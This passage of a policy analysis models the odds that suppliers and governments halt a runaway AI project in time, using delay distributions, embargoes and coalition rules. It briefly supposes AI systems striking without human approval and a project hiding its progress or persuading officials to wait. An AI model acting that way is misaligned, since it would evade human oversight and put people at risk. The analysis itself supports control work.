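China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but the United States has ten times as many older chips in storage. Mutual destruction would therefore leave China much further behind. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but any detection error far more dangerous.

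Its preferred starting point is to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. An explosion after a collapse would then be slower. Governments could also add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas removing chips would mean destroying valuable data centres. The disadvantage is that better software is more likely to reach secret projects. Companies could reduce this risk by favouring algorithms that work well only on very large systems or specially designed chips.

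A supplier embargo also freezes the project's hardware, but not everyone else's. If total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the years since 2022, it would be eleven times as large after two years. A project stopped by the embargo in month 12 could then try to buy enough hardware to regain its old share of the total. If it succeeded at once, it would work about five times as fast as before, and its remaining 5.7 months of work would take five weeks.

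Suppliers could prevent this jump by limiting deliveries after the embargo. But even if the project received no new chips, it would be only 5.7 months from the finish line when it resumed. So before letting it restart, suppliers would need a way to stop it again within weeks, such as an agreement with the host government to cut off its electricity.

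## How do very long delays change the odds?

If depletion takes three months, the stage estimates add up to a total response lag of 5.5 months when every stage is quick, 20 months in the middle case and 123 months when every stage is slow. A 12-month lag would meet the accelerating project's 17.7-month deadline, but an 18-month lag would miss it. Suppliers therefore need to know the probability that the lag is shorter than the deadline, P(L < T), not just a single estimate of the lag.

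### From one lag to a range of lags

A response lag can last years longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero, so an ordinary bell curve describes it badly. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. The lag is then as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it.

Two numbers describe a lognormal lag. One is the median, m, and the other is the spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm. With a median of 12 months and a σ of 0.5, about two thirds of lags fall between 7 and 20 months. With a σ of 1.5, the same share falls between about 3 and 54 months. The chance of being in time is

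P(L < T) = Φ(ln(T/m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a deadline of 17.7 months and a σ of 1.5, ln(17.7/12) is 0.39. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.26, and 60 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. The table does the same for other cases, all with a median lag of 12 months (own calculation, like the other results for the running example in this section).

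| Deadline (months) | Narrow spread, σ = 0.5 | Medium spread, σ = 1 | Wide spread, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 17.7 (accelerating project) | 78% | 65% | 60% |
| 45 (constant doublings) | over 99% | 91% | 81% |

A wide spread of lags lowers the odds of a response arriving in time when the deadline is longer than the median lag, because only unusually slow responses fail. It raises the odds when the deadline is shorter, because only unusually fast responses succeed. For example, if the first doubling took 1.5 months instead of 4.5, all ten would take about six months. Suppliers typically take twelve months, so they would have to respond at least twice as fast as usual. That happens in 32 per cent of cases with the wide spread but only 8 per cent with the narrow one.

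With the wide spread, the response arrives in time more often than not, even though the average lag is 37 months, longer than the 17.7 months available. A few extremely long delays pull the average up to three times the median, so it is a misleading guide to the odds.

Making the lag more predictable can improve the odds as much as shortening it. With the wide spread and the 17.7-month deadline, halving the median lag from twelve months to six raises the chance of success from 60 to 76 per cent. Keeping the median at twelve months and narrowing σ to 0.5 instead raises it to 78 per cent.

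### Do real delays have long tails?

People do urgent things first, which is one reason to expect delays to vary widely. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) models a person who keeps a list of tasks, always does the most important one and then adds a new task of random importance. Most tasks get done almost at once, but an unimportant one waits until nothing on the list outranks it. In the simulations, the share of tasks that wait a time τ falls only in proportion to 1/τ, so very long waits are fairly common, even with a list of just two tasks. If people handled tasks at random or in order of arrival, very long waits would be exponentially rare.

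A warning about an AI project also competes with a government's other business. If the model is roughly right, the delay depends mostly on how much priority officials give the warning. They would handle an obvious emergency within days, while a disputed warning might wait behind a budget, an election and a war.

Barabási supported the model with a university's e-mail records, and researchers have disputed the exact shape of the tail ever since. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral re-examined the same records, which cover 83 days, in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* and rejected his power law. A combination of two lognormals, with peaks at about an hour and about two days, fitted the reply times better. They also noted that the records don't show which messages are replies. *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication* (2013) measured reply times by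 people's activity instead of by the clock, and power laws with a cut-off fitted those times well. Both shapes allow much longer delays than an exponential distribution does, so the disagreement affects the odds of being in time less than the width of the spread does.

Large organisational projects are a closer comparison to an embargo than e-mail is, since they need budgets, approvals and the cooperation of many people. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects in companies and American government agencies. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average was 1.8 times the estimate and the worst was 280 times.

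For 962 of the projects, they also had planned and actual durations. The schedule overruns again followed a power law, though with a thinner tail than the cost overruns. According to that fit, about 24 per cent of the projects that ran at least 8 per cent late took more than twice as long as planned, and 3 per cent took more than five times as long (own calculation). They also cite an older study of 106 software projects at one company, in which projects took twice as long as estimated on average and the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution.

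These schedule data point towards the narrow spread. Among the late projects, the logarithm of the overrun has a standard deviation of about 0.43 (own calculation). But a first-ever embargo on an AI project lacks the manager, contract and plan that an IT project has. Reading 5.5 and 123 months as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the lag gives a σ of about 0.94. That may be too wide, since independent stages would rarely all be fast or all be slow.

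If the median delay is the middle estimate of 20 months, then with that spread the response has a 45 per cent chance of arriving before the 17.7-month deadline and an 80 per cent chance of arriving before the 45-month one.

The IT data leave out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record how those ended. Responses to an AI project could fail in the same way, for example if talks never produce an embargo. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the suppliers never act, then even with the narrow spread, the chance of beating the 17.7-month deadline falls from 78 to 63 per cent, and no deadline can raise it above 80 per cent.

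### Why average growth is infinite

Another measure of the danger is the project's average growth before the response takes effect. If the project doubles every 4.5 months, a twelve-month lag means 6.3-fold growth. But if the lag is lognormal, the average growth is infinite, whatever the median and however narrow the spread.

For large enough L, growth during a lag of L months rises faster than the probability of such a lag falls. Growth is e^(0.154L), so its exponent rises in proportion to L. The probability of a very long lag falls roughly as e^(−(ln(L/m))²/2σ²), whose exponent changes only with the square of a logarithm.

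Even with the narrow spread, very long lags make the average growth absurdly large. A lag of more than ten years has a probability of about two in a million, but the project would grow at least 100-million-fold in that time, so this possibility adds more than 200 to the average. A lag of more than twenty years has a probability of one in a billion and adds about twelve million.

Average growth can be infinite even without a lognormal tail. If the lag followed an exponential distribution, average growth would be infinite whenever the average lag exceeded 6.5 months. On the accelerating curve, any chance of a lag beyond 19 months makes the average infinite, because the formula itself reaches infinity at that point.

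The economist Martin Weitzman found the same problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The extra unit is worth most if a catastrophe has left people very poor. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, the answer is finite.

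People have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption rises exponentially, so the expected value of extra consumption becomes infinite. Weitzman avoids this by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation collapsing. He shows in his "dismal theorem" that the expected value grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero, for any finite amount of data.

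Uncertainty about the spread, σ, also makes very long response lags more likely. If σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the chance of a lag longer than ten years is 3.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent if σ is known to be 1. This uncertainty is hard to avoid because each stage estimate rests on only one or two cases.

### What the critics of the dismal theorem add

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but thinks the theorem applies to few real situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that the theorem requires both fat tails and a harm from losing consumption that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and no real society behaves like that.

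In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption level c is proportional to c^k, and α measures how strongly people dislike risk. Expected welfare is finite as long as k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and α is 3.5.

Average growth during the response lag is infinite only because the formula lets the project double for decades, which no project could do. But adding a limit doesn't give a useful average. With the wide spread, average growth is about 230-fold if growth stops after ten doublings. If it stops after 40, roughly where Forethought puts the physical limit for software efficiency, the average is about 40 billion-fold. Weitzman makes the same point about his own theorem, where any limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends mostly on the limit.

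Nordhaus's other objection is more important for suppliers. The dismal theorem doesn't include policies, and a policy should be judged by what it changes. In his example, planners setting building rules near an earthquake fault could prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault soon levels off, the extreme tail doesn't matter much. If it keeps increasing, no best policy exists. And if no measure could prevent the worst outcomes, they make no difference to the choice between measures.

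A government can't use average growth to judge whether halving the lag is worthwhile, because the average is infinite whether the median lag is twelve months or six. It can use the probability that pressure arrives in time, which rises from 60 to 76 per cent with the wide spread when the median lag is halved. Calculating this probability also requires no assumption about what the project does after reaching a decisive advantage, when outside pressure no longer works.

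Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to its technical details. The basic idea, that an unlikely disaster can matter more than everything in the middle of the distribution, still applies to the lag. The unlikely disaster here is a very long delay, and its chance affects the probability that outside pressure arrives in time.

In this probability, a response that arrives a day late counts the same as one that never comes, and a halt at 1,000-fold growth counts as a success even if the project has already done serious harm. Suppliers who worry about earlier harm can also calculate the chance of stopping the project before, say, its fifth doubling. In the accelerating case, five doublings take 14 months, and the narrow spread gives a 62 per cent chance of stopping the project before then.

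### One very long stage

Adding up the typical length of each stage underestimates the typical total. A stage that typically takes three months can finish at most three months early but can finish years late, so delays in some stages usually outweigh time saved in others. If the stage lengths are lognormal and independent, the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians.

The likely cause of a very long total depends on how its parts are distributed. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) describes how an extremely large sum of thin-tailed parts usually arises because several of them were somewhat large, which mathematicians call the conspiracy principle. If the parts have heavy tails, the usual cause is a single enormous one, which is called the catastrophe principle. For instance, a year with many earthquake deaths probably had one huge earthquake rather than many moderate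 ones. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) includes the lognormal among the distributions that follow the catastrophe principle.

If two independent stages each have a median of six months and a σ of 1.5, the chance that at least one takes more than ten years is 4.5 per cent, while the chance that both take more than five years is only 0.4 per cent. The principle that a single stage accounts for a very long delay is exact only for extremely long totals. A lag of 20 months instead of 12 could easily come from several small delays.

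As a simpler example for suppliers, suppose each of the four stages normally takes three months but has a 10 per cent chance of taking 36. The response has a 66 per cent chance of arriving before the 17.7-month deadline, because it does so only if no stage takes 36 months. In 85 per cent of the failures, exactly one stage takes that long. The table shows how different reforms change the odds.

| Reform | Chance of beating the 17.7-month deadline |
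|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Halve the normal length of every stage | 66% |
| Remove the risk of a long delay from one stage | 73% |
| Halve the risk of a long delay in every stage | 81% |
| Limit every stage to eight months | 95% |

Halving the normal length of a stage doesn't help because one 36-month stage is enough to miss the deadline. AI tools that speed up routine analysis would help little unless they also prevented the rare long delay. A time limit works much better because the response can then meet the deadline despite one long stage, though not two. Governments could approximate this by agreeing that an embargo will start automatically after eight months of negotiation unless they vote to cancel it. But they can't impose a time limit on detection, and the time depletion takes depends on the project's stocks.

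### When a crisis delays everything

All of this assumes the stages are independent. A war or a financial crisis could simultaneously distract the people who look for warning signs, the ministers who decide and the diplomats who negotiate. The project itself could have the same effect by persuading officials in several countries that there is nothing to worry about.

*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) shows that the single-long-delay rule still holds for dependent delays if their shared cause has only a limited effect on the chance of extreme delays. The rule fails if the dependence is very strong, for example when two delays are always equal.

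Suppose the long delays in the four-stage example always come together, with a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that stretches every stage to 36 months. The response then has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, up from 66 per cent with separate risks at each stage, because the long delays occur in fewer cases. But the lag in those cases is much longer, at twelve years, and limiting each stage to eight months no longer gets the response there in time, since four such stages take 32 months. If the crisis is added to the separate risks instead of replacing them, the chance of arriving in time falls to 59 per cent.

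Delays can also spread from one stage to the next. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that cost overruns spreading in this way could explain extreme IT costs. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no influence on any other, while one affected 75 others. In each run, one random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it, and those could pass it on in turn. The initial overruns were spread evenly over a fixed range, yet the total costs followed a power law. In a response to an AI project, detection could be like the highly connected component, because weak evidence makes it harder for the first government to decide and then harder to convince the others.

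### Does one supplier suffice, or must all of them act?

The odds also depend on how many suppliers have to act. Suppose there are three independent suppliers and each has a 60 per cent chance of acting in time, about what the wide spread gives for the 17.7-month deadline. If any one of them can stop the project, the response fails only if all three are late:

1 − 0.4³ = 94 per cent.

If the project continues unless all three act, the chance is only

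0.6³ = 22 per cent.

If n suppliers each act in time with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that all do is pⁿ. With five suppliers and p = 0.6, these chances are 99 and 8 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all three suppliers in a group act in time, each would need about a 97 per cent chance of doing so.

The difference is just as large when measured in time. With a median lag of twelve months and the wide spread, the fastest of the three suppliers typically acts after 3.5 months and the slowest after 41. The table compares the arrangements for each deadline.

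| Deadline (months) | One particular supplier | Any one of three | Any two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32% | 69% | 24% | 3% |
| 17.7 | 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 45 | 81% | 99% | 91% | 53% |

Which column applies depends on the structure of the supply chain. One company stopping is enough if the three make different things that the project can't do without, but all three have to stop if they sell the same thing. Real supply chains combine the two. If a project needs three inputs, each with two competing sellers that have a 60 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that both sellers of a given input act in time is 36 per cent. The chance that this happens for at least one of the three inputs is 74 per cent.

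A supplier without competitors is especially valuable to a coalition. ASML, for example, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. A host government that can cut off the electricity is even more valuable, because cutting power works within days.

Letting any one supplier act alone raises the risk of a mistaken cutoff. If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly cutting off a harmless project, the chance of at least one mistake is 27 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance of a false cutoff is 0.1 per cent. Requiring two of the three is a compromise, with a 65 per cent chance of being in time and a 3 per cent chance of a false cutoff. How much weight suppliers put on mistakes depends on whether they can quickly reverse a cutoff. Restoring electricity is easy, but repairing a broken alliance or a ruined company is much harder.

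Suppliers aren't fully independent, since they read the same intelligence and face the same crises. Suppose there are three, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of acting in time when conditions are good and a 30 per cent chance when they are not, with each case equally likely. Each supplier's average chance is still 60 per cent. But compared with three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one acts in time falls from 94 to 83 per cent, while the chance that all three do rises from 22 to 38 per cent. Shared evidence therefore helps most when everybody has to agree, and a coalition that needs only one member to act does better if its members watch different indicators and decide separately.

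### When the deadline is uncertain too

So far the deadline has been a fixed date. In reality, suppliers don't know it any better than they know their own lag. If the two are independent, the chance of being in time is

P(L < T) = ∫ P(L < t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) is the probability density of the deadline. The integral takes the chance of beating each possible deadline and weights it by how likely that deadline is.

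Suppose the project is equally likely to accelerate, with a deadline of 17.7 months, or to double at a constant pace, with a deadline of 45 months. The chance that outside pressure arrives in time is then the average of the chances under each deadline. With a median lag of twelve months and the narrow spread, those chances are 78 per cent and almost 100 per cent, which average to 89 per cent. Averaging the two deadlines first would give 31 months and a chance of 97 per cent, which is too optimistic because the extra time in the slow case can't make up for the missing time in the fast one.

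If the lag and the deadline are both lognormal, with medians m_L and m_T and spreads σ_L and σ_T, the integral has an exact solution:

P(L < T) = Φ(ln(m_T/m_L)/√(σ_L² + σ_T²)).

Uncertainty about the deadline therefore works like a wider spread in the lag, and pushes the odds towards 50 per cent. In the model by Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, and the resulting range of 9.7 to 31.9 months for the date of infinite growth fits a lognormal with a median of 17.6 months and a σ of about 0.36. A response that takes exactly twelve months comes before that date 86 per cent of the time. A narrow spread of 0.5 in the lag lowers this to 73 per cent, and the wide spread lowers it to 60 per cent. That last figure is almost the same as with a fixed deadline, so better forecasts of the deadline barely change the odds when the lag is this unpredictable.

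The lag and the deadline may also depend on each other. A project that accelerates sharply is easier to notice, which would shorten the lag when the deadline is early. If the correlation between their logarithms is 0.5, the chance of being in time rises from 73 to 80 per cent. But a faster project may also be better at hiding its progress or persuading officials to wait, which would lengthen the lag when the deadline is early. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance falls to 70 per cent.
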